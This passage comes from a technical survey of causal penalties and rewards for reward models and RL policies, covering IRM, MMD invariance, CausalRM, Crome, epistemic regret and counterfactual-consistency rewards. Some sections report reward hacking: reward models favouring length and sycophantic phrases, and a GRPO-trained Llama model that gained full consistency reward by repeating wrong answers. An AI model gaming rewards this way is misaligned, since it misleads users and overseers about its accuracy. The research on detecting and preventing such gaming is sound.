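| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 came fairly close to the model that could not see colour, although nobody told it that colour was the problem.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating reinforcement-learning episodes as environments in the same way. The direct analogue for a policy is a representation for which the same rule for choosing actions is best in every environment, but this is a weaker test than the one for predictions. Among rules that use only colour, "avoid red" is best in both warehouses because red shelves are worse in both, even though the strength of the correlation differs. The test would therefore miss the problem unless the correlation reversed in some environment. Applying the penalty to predicted rewards would detect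 it, since 0.64 and 0.58 differ.

Another option is to prevent the policy from using suspect inputs. On three variants of a task in which a cart balances a pole, da Costa Cunha and colleagues test a version of PPO that ignores spurious features by construction. They report that it removes between 99.8% and 100% of the performance gap that those features cause. This is expected, because a feature that the policy never uses can't mislead it. Finding out which features are spurious is harder.

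### Why invariance is hard to learn

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while $d_e$ others have one that varies between environments. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, a linear IRM predictor ignores the varying ones only when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, some predictor that uses *only* the varying features gets a lower training error than the best invariant one. Text has many incidental features, such as length, tone, formatting and word choice, but a preference dataset seldom comes from more than a few clearly distinct sources.

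The result is worse for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data. Far from that data, it behaves like a predictor trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations reverse. This is possible because the training environments hardly overlap, so a flexible model can in effect memorise them and behave invariantly only on them.

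The practical penalty can also fail on very simple problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a label with two features. One feature matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Average loss | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
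|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 is worse than no penalty here because its penalty depends on only one number per environment. With labels of +1 and −1, the right prediction in the first training environment is 0.946 when both features point to +1, and 0.385 when only the reliable one does. The predictor whose IRMv1 penalty is zero gives 0.956 and 0.294. It is slightly overconfident in the common case and underconfident in the rarer one, and the two errors cancel in the gradient. All three predictors still choose the same label every time, so in this example the penalty harms confidence but not accuracy.

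Later work has narrowed the claims for IRM without settling when it is worth using. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the original guarantee covers only linear models and sufficiently diverse environments. Kamath and colleagues cite Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that ordinary training, with modern networks and data augmentation, performed as well as any method designed for new environments. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, still presents IRM as a way to recover causal features if the environments are diverse enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results imply that, in the non-linear case, the training environments must roughly cover every environment the model will meet, and ordinary training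 would also do well with such data.

### Counterfactual invariance in a reward model

In language-model training, spurious features usually enter through the reward model, a network that learns to score responses from pairs that people have compared. The standard loss for a prompt $x$ is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response people chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy learns to pad its answers. A causal term aims to stop the policy from earning reward through such features.

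Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, a study from Meta, start from a strict definition. Let $Z$ be a spurious factor such as length, and let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been if $Z$ had been $z$. The reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

In other words, a 100-word answer would get the same score if its author had made the same points in 50 words. Nobody has the 50-word version, so this condition can't be checked directly. Wang and colleagues therefore derive an observable consequence from it. In their causal graph, the part of a response that $Z$ does not influence is statistically independent of $Z$, so a reward that depends only on that part must be too. Long and short answers should then get the same *distribution* of rewards.

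To enforce this, they sort the responses into $M$ bins by length, or by whatever the spurious factor is, and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its squared form is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s, s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r, s)]$$

where $r, r'$ are independent draws from $P$, $s, s'$ are independent draws from $Q$, and $k$ is a similarity function such as $e^{-(r-s)^2/2}$. If rewards are no more similar within a bin than between bins, the result is zero. The full loss is

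$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big] + \lambda \sum_{m, m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

The MMD term is a regulariser for the reward model. The policy itself trains on the resulting score as usual.

### Why independence is the wrong target in some datasets

Wang and colleagues state that independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. For example, suppose half of the answers at every length are correct, and a reward model gives 1 to long correct answers and short wrong ones, and 0 to the rest. Half the answers in each length bin get 1, so the MMD penalty is zero. But padding a short correct answer until it counts as long changes its reward from 0 to 1.

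Independence is also not always necessary for counterfactual invariance. Suppose careful writers produce answers that are both longer and better, so that 70% of long answers are correct and 30% of short ones are. The ideal reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is counterfactually invariant, since padding does not change correctness, but long answers average 0.7 and short ones 0.3. With the similarity function above, the ideal reward incurs a penalty of 0.13. Subtracting 0.4 from the reward for every long answer cuts the penalty to 0.008, but now a correct long answer gets 0.6 and an equally correct short one gets 1. The penalty has created a bias against long answers because the writer's care is a confounder of length and quality, which Wang and colleagues' graph leaves out. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that force features to have the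 same distribution everywhere, since the distribution of a causal feature may itself change between environments.

Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. In the last example, if people always choose correct answers, the ideal reward is 1 for every chosen answer and 0 for every rejected one, so it incurs no penalty. However, the conditional version goes wrong when the spurious factor affects people's choices, which is the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose quality and length are unrelated, but people accept any answer that is good or long. Every short answer they accept is good, while only half of the long ones are. The ideal reward therefore averages 1 for accepted short answers and 0.5 for accepted long ones, and the conditional penalty pushes the model to close that gap. Acceptance is a collider, so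 looking only at accepted answers makes quality and length appear related.

The better version therefore depends on *why* the feature and the labels are correlated, and preference data alone may not reveal that.

### The Meta experiments

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on four kinds of bias. In each case they trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B and then used PPO to train a policy against it.

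To test sycophancy, they wrote prompts in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They then added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. It makes sense that the conditional penalty did better, because responses with the phrase were better on average in this dataset. But the user's suggestion in these prompts is always correct, so the phrase is true. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but not that it stops a model from agreeing with false beliefs. The measure is also very strict, since a prompt with the phrase in 49 of 50 responses does not count.

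To study length bias, they trained 60 policies with the causal penalty and 56 with an ordinary reward model, most of them with an explicit length penalty. At a given length, the causal policies generally beat the starting model more often than the others did. Raising $\lambda$ also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. This reduces length bias up to a point, but a strong enough preference for short answers would also be a bias.

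The concept experiments used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. Wang and colleagues filtered the data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food on Yelp, then trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Bias here is the average size of the shift in a model's predictions towards either label when a concept appears, so zero is best.

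| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy with concept | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Accuracy with concept | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | Accuracy with concept | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional version always had the least bias, but on IMDB it was not much more accurate than a coin flip. A coin flip has no bias, so a low bias score means little unless the model is also accurate. On Amazon, the unconditional version removed most of the bias but slightly reduced accuracy.

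For discrimination, they used 35,567 preference pairs that mention age, gender or race, sorted into 60 demographic bins. They then measured how much these attributes changed the policy's answers to questions such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Most of the improvement came from cases where only a person's name suggested their race and gender, although the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender in those cases from 0.181 to 0.264. Overall response quality changed little.

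Both versions clearly reduced the biases they targeted, and the tests covered trained policies as well as reward models. Neither version was reliably better. The conditional one did better on sycophancy and two of the review datasets, and the unconditional one did better on discrimination and IMDB. A designer would probably have to try both and measure quality as well as bias.

### Separating causal from non-causal factors

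The MMD penalty works only on features that somebody has named in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove that requirement. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's internal summary of a response into a causal part $z^c$ with 128 numbers and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ with 512. The reward depends only on $z^c$. The training loss is

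$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the standard preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ keeps the parts informative by requiring that a decoder can rebuild the original summary from them. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of an adversary, a small extra network trained to predict people's preferences from $z^{nc}$ alone. Training the adversary reduces this error, while a reversed gradient trains the rest of the network to increase it, which drives information about preferences out of $z^{nc}$.

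It isn't obvious that this removes spurious features. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, the adversary can use it, so the reversed gradient pushes length out of the non-causal part. The preference loss meanwhile pulls length into the causal part, and only the limit on information counteracts this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering true causal mechanisms from preference data alone is an open problem in general, and their proof that $z^c$ can be identified needs extra assumptions about variability and invariance.

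The method nonetheless did well in tests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then added it at random to 30% of test responses. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred response 59.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for one with the MMD penalty and 70.6% for CausalRM. CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than when it was trained on clean data. Its average score for correct mathematical solutions also varied less with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between length groups, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty. When the researchers changed the final answer, which should matter, CausalRM's score changed more than the other models' scores did. When they removed both limits on information, accuracy on the added-phrase test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, a larger drop than removing any other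 component caused. This is consistent with the limits being responsible for much of CausalRM's accuracy on that test.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems that the policies solved.

| Reward model | Same sources as training | Five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.8 | 83.1 |
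| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

GoalRM is a non-causal method that trains the reward model to represent the goal of a response. It accounts for most of the gain over the standard model, and CausalRM adds 1.1 to 1.5 points. A fourth reward model, InfoRM, has an information limit but no separate causal part. Its policy solved only 48.0% of the problems from the training sources, but that figure exaggerates the value of the causal part because the policy often left out the required answer format. In open-ended dialogue on new benchmarks, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 51.3% of comparisons and the standard policy in 16.1%, with ties in the rest. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with the MMD penalty only as reward models, so it remains unclear which produces better policies.

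### Specifying what matters instead of what does not

Answers have far more irrelevant features than relevant ones, so it may be easier to list the relevant ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite approximates an intervention on that attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

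Rewrites also change incidental features. A clearer answer may be longer, for instance. Crome therefore takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. Neither one answers it, so they should get equal scores, and any difference must come from features such as length or style. The loss for these tied pairs is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

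Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting with perfect rewrites, the reward model's error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes, while the number of environments required by linear IRM grows linearly with that number. Crome's advantage comes from intervening on the answers, though real rewrites are imperfect.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 81.2% to 87.8%, with the largest gains in safety and reasoning. An earlier augmentation method, RRM, reached 82.5%. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless edit, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments, although it wasn't trained on them. With the standard preference loss, however, Crome scored 65.8% on difficult chat questions, compared with 69.2% for RRM. Training on both rewrites and tied pairs worked better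 than training on rewrites alone, so both parts of the method seem useful.

The list of attributes is a causal assumption. If the language model that writes it counts a confident tone as part of quality, the rewrites will train the reward model to score confident answers higher. Srivastava and colleagues tried a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, for the lists and rewrites, and Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench by 85.2% to 82.5%. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, but different language models may well share the same misconceptions about quality.

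Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-$N$ selection, in which a fixed model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks one. With $N = 4$, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's pick to the ordinary reward model's in 28% of cases and the reverse in 14%. With $N = 32$, the figures were 45% and 22%. The growing lead is encouraging, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model. But training with PPO or GRPO is a much harder test, because it can push a policy towards responses that the original model would almost never produce.

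## Rewarding answers that stay consistent under interventions

Penalties on spurious features limit what a model can rely on, but they don't test whether it can say what would happen under an intervention. A more direct causal term rewards good answers to that question. The answers can be compared with the result of an experiment, an answer key, or the model's own earlier answer. Using the model's earlier answer requires the least outside knowledge about causes, but it is also the easiest to game.

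### Epistemic regret minimisation

Chang (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposes charging an agent for wrong forecasts about interventions even when it completes its task. Chang calls this epistemic regret minimisation. (The abbreviation, ERM, more often stands for empirical risk minimisation, which just means training a model to make few errors on its data.) The agent keeps an explicit causal graph $G_t$, and its loss is

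$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(Y \mid do(X), G_t)\ \|\ P_{\text{obs}}(Y \mid do(X))\big) + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(G_t)$$

The KL divergence is the epistemic regret. It compares the outcomes the graph predicts for an intervention with those the agent observes when it carries the intervention out. The last term, with weight $\mu$, penalises inconsistent graphs, such as those whose arrows form a loop.

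Suppose the warehouse robot puts a package on a blue shelf far from the dock. This is a good choice, so its task loss is zero. But it made the choice because it believes that red paint causes falls, and it forecasts a fall rate of 0.64 for shelves that somebody paints red. The true rate is 0.40, so its epistemic regret is

$$0.64 \ln\frac{0.64}{0.40} + 0.36 \ln\frac{0.36}{0.60} \approx 0.117 \text{ nats}$$

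where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The robot's forecast of 0.16 for shelves painted blue has a regret of 0.136. A robot that forecasts 0.40 for both has none.

The true fall rate has to come from experiments. Chang shows that $\ln(2m/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ interventions are enough to estimate the probabilities of $m$ possible outcomes to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. To estimate the fall rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the robot would need to paint about 880 shelves. If an error of up to 0.12, half the gap between 0.64 and 0.40, were acceptable, about 150 shelves would be enough.

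### Whether the extra term prevents entrenchment

An agent that keeps getting right answers from a wrong causal model can become more committed to that model as a result. Chang's main theorem is that epistemic regret rules this out. In the proof, Chang notes that a wrong graph mispredicts at least one intervention, so the loss is at least $\lambda$ times a positive number, and concludes that a non-zero gradient always pushes the agent to revise its graph.

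That conclusion doesn't follow, because a loss can be positive where its gradient is zero. Suppose a single weight $w$ determines the robot's forecast for red-painted shelves, which is $0.64 + w^2 - w^3$. At $w \approx 1.17$ the forecast is 0.40 and the regret is zero. At $w = 0$ the forecast is 0.64, the regret is 0.117, and the gradient is zero. A small change to $w$ in either direction makes the forecast worse, so a robot that starts at $w = 0$ stays there. This example is contrived, but the proof doesn't rule out similar local minima in real networks. The bound does establish the weaker but still useful result that if a right model and a wrong one do equally well on the task, the right one has a lower total loss.

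Training on the regret might also fail to change the policy. In Chang's system, the graph is stored outside the language model, so the regret, as defined, has no gradient with respect to the model's weights. A designer could instead train one network to produce both forecasts and actions. That network might learn to forecast 0.40 and still avoid red shelves, because learning an accurate forecast does not make the policy use it.

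### An experiment that trained nothing

Chang tested the idea on six language models with frozen weights, so the test did not minimise the loss above and provides no evidence about how the causal term would affect a trained policy. In the full proposal, the system counts the experiments that support or contradict each arrow, deletes arrows with too little support, and adds the revised graph to the model's prompt. The test replaced these steps with written feedback.

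The test used 1,360 short scenarios from the CausalT5K benchmark. Each describes a correlation and a causal claim that the correlation seems to support, but the benchmark labels every claim invalid. In one scenario, the claim is that Prohibition caused criminal networks to expand. It is labelled invalid because historical records mostly cover the networks that survived. When a model wrongly accepted a claim, Chang tried two follow-up prompts. One asked whether the model was sure and told it to re-evaluate the causal link. The other told the model it was wrong and gave the benchmark's explanation.

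| Model | Claims wrongly accepted | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | | |

The sixth model was Llama 3.3 70B. Claude made only 12 errors, too few for a reliable correction rate. (The paper's list of model versions gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.)

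The paper's abstract reports that epistemic feedback "recovers 53-59% of entrenched errors". These figures are actually the percentage-point differences between the two follow-up prompts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 Turbo. The difference was close to zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, and the GPT-5.2 figures rest on only about 50 errors.

The comparison can't show that the explanation improved a model's causal reasoning. The questions have two possible answers, and the second prompt stated that the model's first answer was wrong, so a model could correct itself without using the explanation. A fairer control would have stated that the answer was wrong without giving a reason. The error rates are also hard to interpret, because a model that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score.

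Some of the benchmark's answers are also questionable. Chang flags three for review, including one about price caps on grain whose explanation describes the mechanism it rejects. In another scenario, all six models agreed that monetary policy caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, a standard view among economists. All six changed their answer after reading a critique about survivorship bias, which may show willingness to revise a causal belief or deference to a confident critic. Chang also acknowledges that the benchmark supplied the critiques and that generating them in deployment remains unsolved.

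### Double counterfactual consistency

Experiments and expert critiques are expensive. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a reward that needs neither, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, makes up a change to it, and answers the changed question. It then makes up a second change that undoes the first, and answers again. If $\hat Y_1$ is the first answer and $\hat Y_3$ the last, the reward is

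$$C = \mathbb{1}\{\hat Y_1 = \hat Y_3\}$$

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue, and the remaining 25 are OLED. The model changes the problem so that a promotion sells 5 more smart TVs while total sales stay the same, and gets 20 OLED sets. It then removes the promotion and gets 25 again, so it passes. In another example, the model has to undo a change to the total number of toys in a collection. It restores the total but also changes the number of stuffed animals, so it gets 16 instead of 14 and fails.

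Lin and colleagues used this reward with GRPO on six open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They took batches of 64 test questions without their answers, sampled 32 responses to each, and trained a small set of added weights for four passes through the batch. They then measured accuracy on the same questions. The prompt included a few worked examples built from labelled counterfactuals, so the method still needs some labels. They also tried the consistency test without training, resampling until the first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average.

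The clearest gains came on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. One alteration inserted a condition that changes the answer, and the other added irrelevant information. Using the consistency test for either training or resampling substantially improved on asking the model directly and on giving it worked examples, and training did slightly better than resampling. The Qwen models were an exception on the problems with irrelevant information, because worked examples hurt their performance. On the original GSM8K problems, the method added little or nothing to the worked examples.

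Results were mixed on CruxEval, which asks models to predict what short Python programs do. When the researchers altered a string in each program, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that when a question already contains a difficult change, models struggle to invent another and reverse it.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the interventions. Answering a question twice and keeping only answers that agree often raises accuracy without any causal reasoning, and neither baseline tests this. Resampling also did almost as well as training, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from filtering out unreliable answers. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, discussed earlier, needed a random-score control for a similar reason.

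### How to pass without reasoning about causes

The reward does not depend on the answer to the changed question, so a model can pass without counterfactual reasoning. Here are the rewards that several kinds of response to the television problem would receive.

| Behaviour | Original | With promotion | Promotion cancelled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 25 | 20 | 25 | 1 |
| Ignores both changes | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
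| Forgets the analogue sets every time | 30 | 25 | 30 | 1 |
| Handles the promotion, then fails to cancel it | 25 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The model that ignores both changes gets full reward, while the one that handles the promotion correctly but then makes a mistake gets none. A causal model that is consistently wrong also passes. For example, a robot is consistent if it forecasts 0.64 for a shelf painted red, 0.16 after somebody repaints it blue, and 0.64 after somebody repaints it red.

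GRPO makes this worse, because ignoring the changes earns a pass more reliably than working through them. Suppose that 16 of 32 responses try to work through the changes and 10 of them pass, while the other 16 repeat the first answer and all pass. Each pass gets an advantage of about +0.48 and each failure about −2.08. The first group then averages about −0.48 and the second about +0.48, so the update favours repeating the first answer.

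Lin and colleagues anticipated this shortcut and observed it when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for five passes. One problem asked for Randolph's age but told the model to answer 0 unless he was at least 63 years older than Sydney. He is only 5 years older, so the correct answer was 0, but the model answered 55, his actual age. It then made up a change to the problem and failed to undo it. In its reasoning about the last version, it concluded that Randolph should give a random number, but it still answered 55. The model earned full reward despite these errors.

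Their main remedy is to stop training early, which limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive. It's hard to know when to stop because the consistency score keeps rising as the model learns to repeat itself. Somebody therefore has to check accuracy on labelled questions or read the traces, which gives up part of the method's advantage.

They also suggest generating the three answers in separate calls, so that the model can't see its first answer and copy it when it writes its last. But a model can still ignore both changes and solve the original problem twice, or invent a change that makes no difference. Requiring the middle answer to differ would be wrong, since painting a red shelf blue should leave the forecast at 0.40. Lin and colleagues worry that passing gradients through three calls is difficult, but GRPO doesn't need those gradients, though the extra calls do take more compute.

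*Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization*, from *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026), also adds counterfactual rewards to GRPO, but uses them to score how robust and effective a reasoning pattern is. The most reliable way to repair double counterfactual consistency would be to check the middle answer against the correct answer, which requires labels.

### Training on labelled counterfactuals

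*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides those labels by using problems with known rules. In one puzzle, Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 sweets and Bill if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10. The model has to determine whether Dave is happy, and whether he would be if Anna's mood were the opposite.

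Suppose Anna gets 5 sweets, Bill 7 and Dave 3. Dave is happy, but he wouldn't be if Anna were unhappy, so her happiness is *necessary* for his. If a model answers that Dave is happy and would be even if Anna weren't, the first answer is right, but the pair wrongly implies that her happiness isn't necessary. Hüyük and colleagues therefore measure an inconsistency rate, or how often a model's pair of answers misclassifies necessity, sufficiency (whether an absent cause would have produced the effect) or their counterparts for other cases.

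They compared three ways of training a small model, Phi-3 Mini. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones among its own samples. Causal consistency feedback also uses DPO, but ranks pairs of factual and counterfactual answers by how many of the four relationships they classify correctly.

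They then tested whether the training carried over to other causal relationships in the same problem. The table shows the inconsistency rate relative to the untrained model, averaged across problems about breast cancer treatment, power line faults and school mathematics. A value above 1 means that training made the model less consistent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Supervised | DPO | Consistency feedback |
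|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A → B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A → C and A → B | B → C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| A → B | Another cause of B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A → B | Another effect of A | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |

Training on the two links of a causal chain helped the model reason about the whole chain. But training on one effect of a cause made it worse at reasoning about another, and consistency feedback did the most harm. This is a problem for any reward that covers only some of an action's effects. For example, a model trained on a drug's effect on blood pressure might get worse at predicting its effect on the kidneys.

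For another cause of the same effect, the factual question stays the same, so supervised training on factual questions alone already reduced inconsistency to 0.49. This makes the good result in that case less impressive. Models that trained on both kinds of question also saw twice as many examples in these three problems. Consistency feedback was the best method in only two of the six rows, so there is little evidence that rewarding the relationship between answers works better than rewarding each answer individually.

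### Reinforcement learning with a causal answer key

An ordinary outcome reward becomes a causal term if the answer key contains correct interventional probabilities. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. Each question describes a causal model with 10 yes-or-no variables, including the graph and all the probabilities, and asks for a distribution. Most of the reward depends on whether the answer matches the key to two decimal places, and the rest is for format. Neither a forecast of 0.64 for a red-painted shelf nor one of 0.42 would receive any reward for accuracy, even though the epistemic regret of 0.42 is only about 0.0008 nats. This reward is similar to Chang's causal term but stricter and less informative, and unlike Chang's term, it has been used to train policies.

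Lu and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised training on the final answers, using Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. All the test questions involved causal models absent from the training data. At 7 billion parameters and above, GRPO did better on questions about associations and interventions, and also when the models were trained on one level of the causal hierarchy and tested on another. After GRPO, the larger models made fewer errors such as treating an intervention as an observation.

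GRPO failed on problems that the models rarely solved before training. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model tried to calculate but usually got the wrong answer, and during training it learned to guess without calculating. On counterfactual questions, models trained with GRPO did worse than supervised ones at every size. A correct solution has to infer the hidden background variables from what happened, then use them in the hypothetical case. The models never attempted this in the traces that the researchers read, and hints about the method barely helped. GRPO models did better on other questions partly because they wrote out their reasoning, which the main supervised models did not. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step also beat the supervised one on associations and interventions.

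Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, had more success with counterfactuals by turning them into questions about code. In one of their programs, a hidden number $r$ lies between 2 and 8. If the input $x$ is above 15, the program returns $x + r$ when $r$ is below 5 and $rx$ otherwise. If $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r - x$. Suppose the model is told that an input of 20 gave an output of 23, and is asked what an input of 10 would have given. It has to infer that $r = 3$ and keep that value, because rerunning the program with a fresh random $r$ would answer a different question. The output for an input of 10 is then $3 - 10 = -7$.

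They trained models on programs with simple if-else branches, then tested them on programs with other structures. The supervised models imitated a stronger model's reasoning, so this comparison is fairer than one between models that reason and models that guess. The table gives the percentage of answers that the 7-billion-parameter model got exactly right.

| Test programs | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO |
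|---|---|---|---|
| Simple if-else, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden variables | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

The GRPO model improved on every structure, including programs with a different causal graph. GRPO also improved results on maths word problems with a hidden quantity, but supervised training did not. Some of these gains were small in absolute terms. The model still answered fewer than 10% of questions about while loops correctly, whereas o4-mini, a general reasoning model without this training, answered 74.4% correctly. An AI judge found that the GRPO models usually followed the right strategy on unfamiliar programs but made mistakes in carrying it out.

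*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports the highest scores. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions of seven types, including average treatment effects and the probability that a cause was necessary. They first trained it on a small number of worked solutions, then used GRPO with rewards based on its final answers and their format.

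| Test | After worked solutions (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 51.0 | 93.5 |
| Questions that require back-door adjustment | 39.2 | 86.5 |
| Two irrelevant facts added | 50.1 | 92.0 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 51.9 | 86.5 |

On the standard questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4%. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction that names the type of causal effect, accuracy fell by about 31 points for the supervised model, but by only 3 on average for the models trained with GRPO and PPO. The causal training barely changed scores on general mathematics.

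These tests change the wording and the available information, but they use the same seven question types as training. They are good evidence that the skill carries over to new problems of those types, but little evidence about other types. The model's success on counterfactual questions contrasts with the failures Lu and colleagues found. The worked solutions may explain the difference, since they gave the model a method that GRPO could then reinforce. The questions also differ, since many of those Chen and colleagues used can be answered by applying a formula to probabilities in the prompt.

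In all four studies, the question states the rules that connect causes to effects. If the prompt describes the warehouse's causal graph, a model trained this way should work out that a red-painted shelf drops 40% of its packages. The studies did not test whether it would suspect the dock from only a list of colours and falls. Rewarding the final answer also leaves open whether the model used the reasoning it wrote (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026).

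## Scoring causal influence inside a language model

One way to check whether a model used the reasoning it wrote is to measure, inside the network, how the answer responds to the words before it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, turn this measurement into a reward. (They work at the University of Notre Dame and are not the Meta group that tested the MMD penalty.) Their method, CE-PO, divides each episode into a prompt $Z$, a reasoning trace $X$ and an answer $Y$, then scores three links: from prompt to reasoning, from reasoning to answer, and from prompt directly to answer. The link scores need no labels, human explanations or second model, and each takes about two seconds to compute for an 8-billion-parameter model.

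### From gradients to a link score

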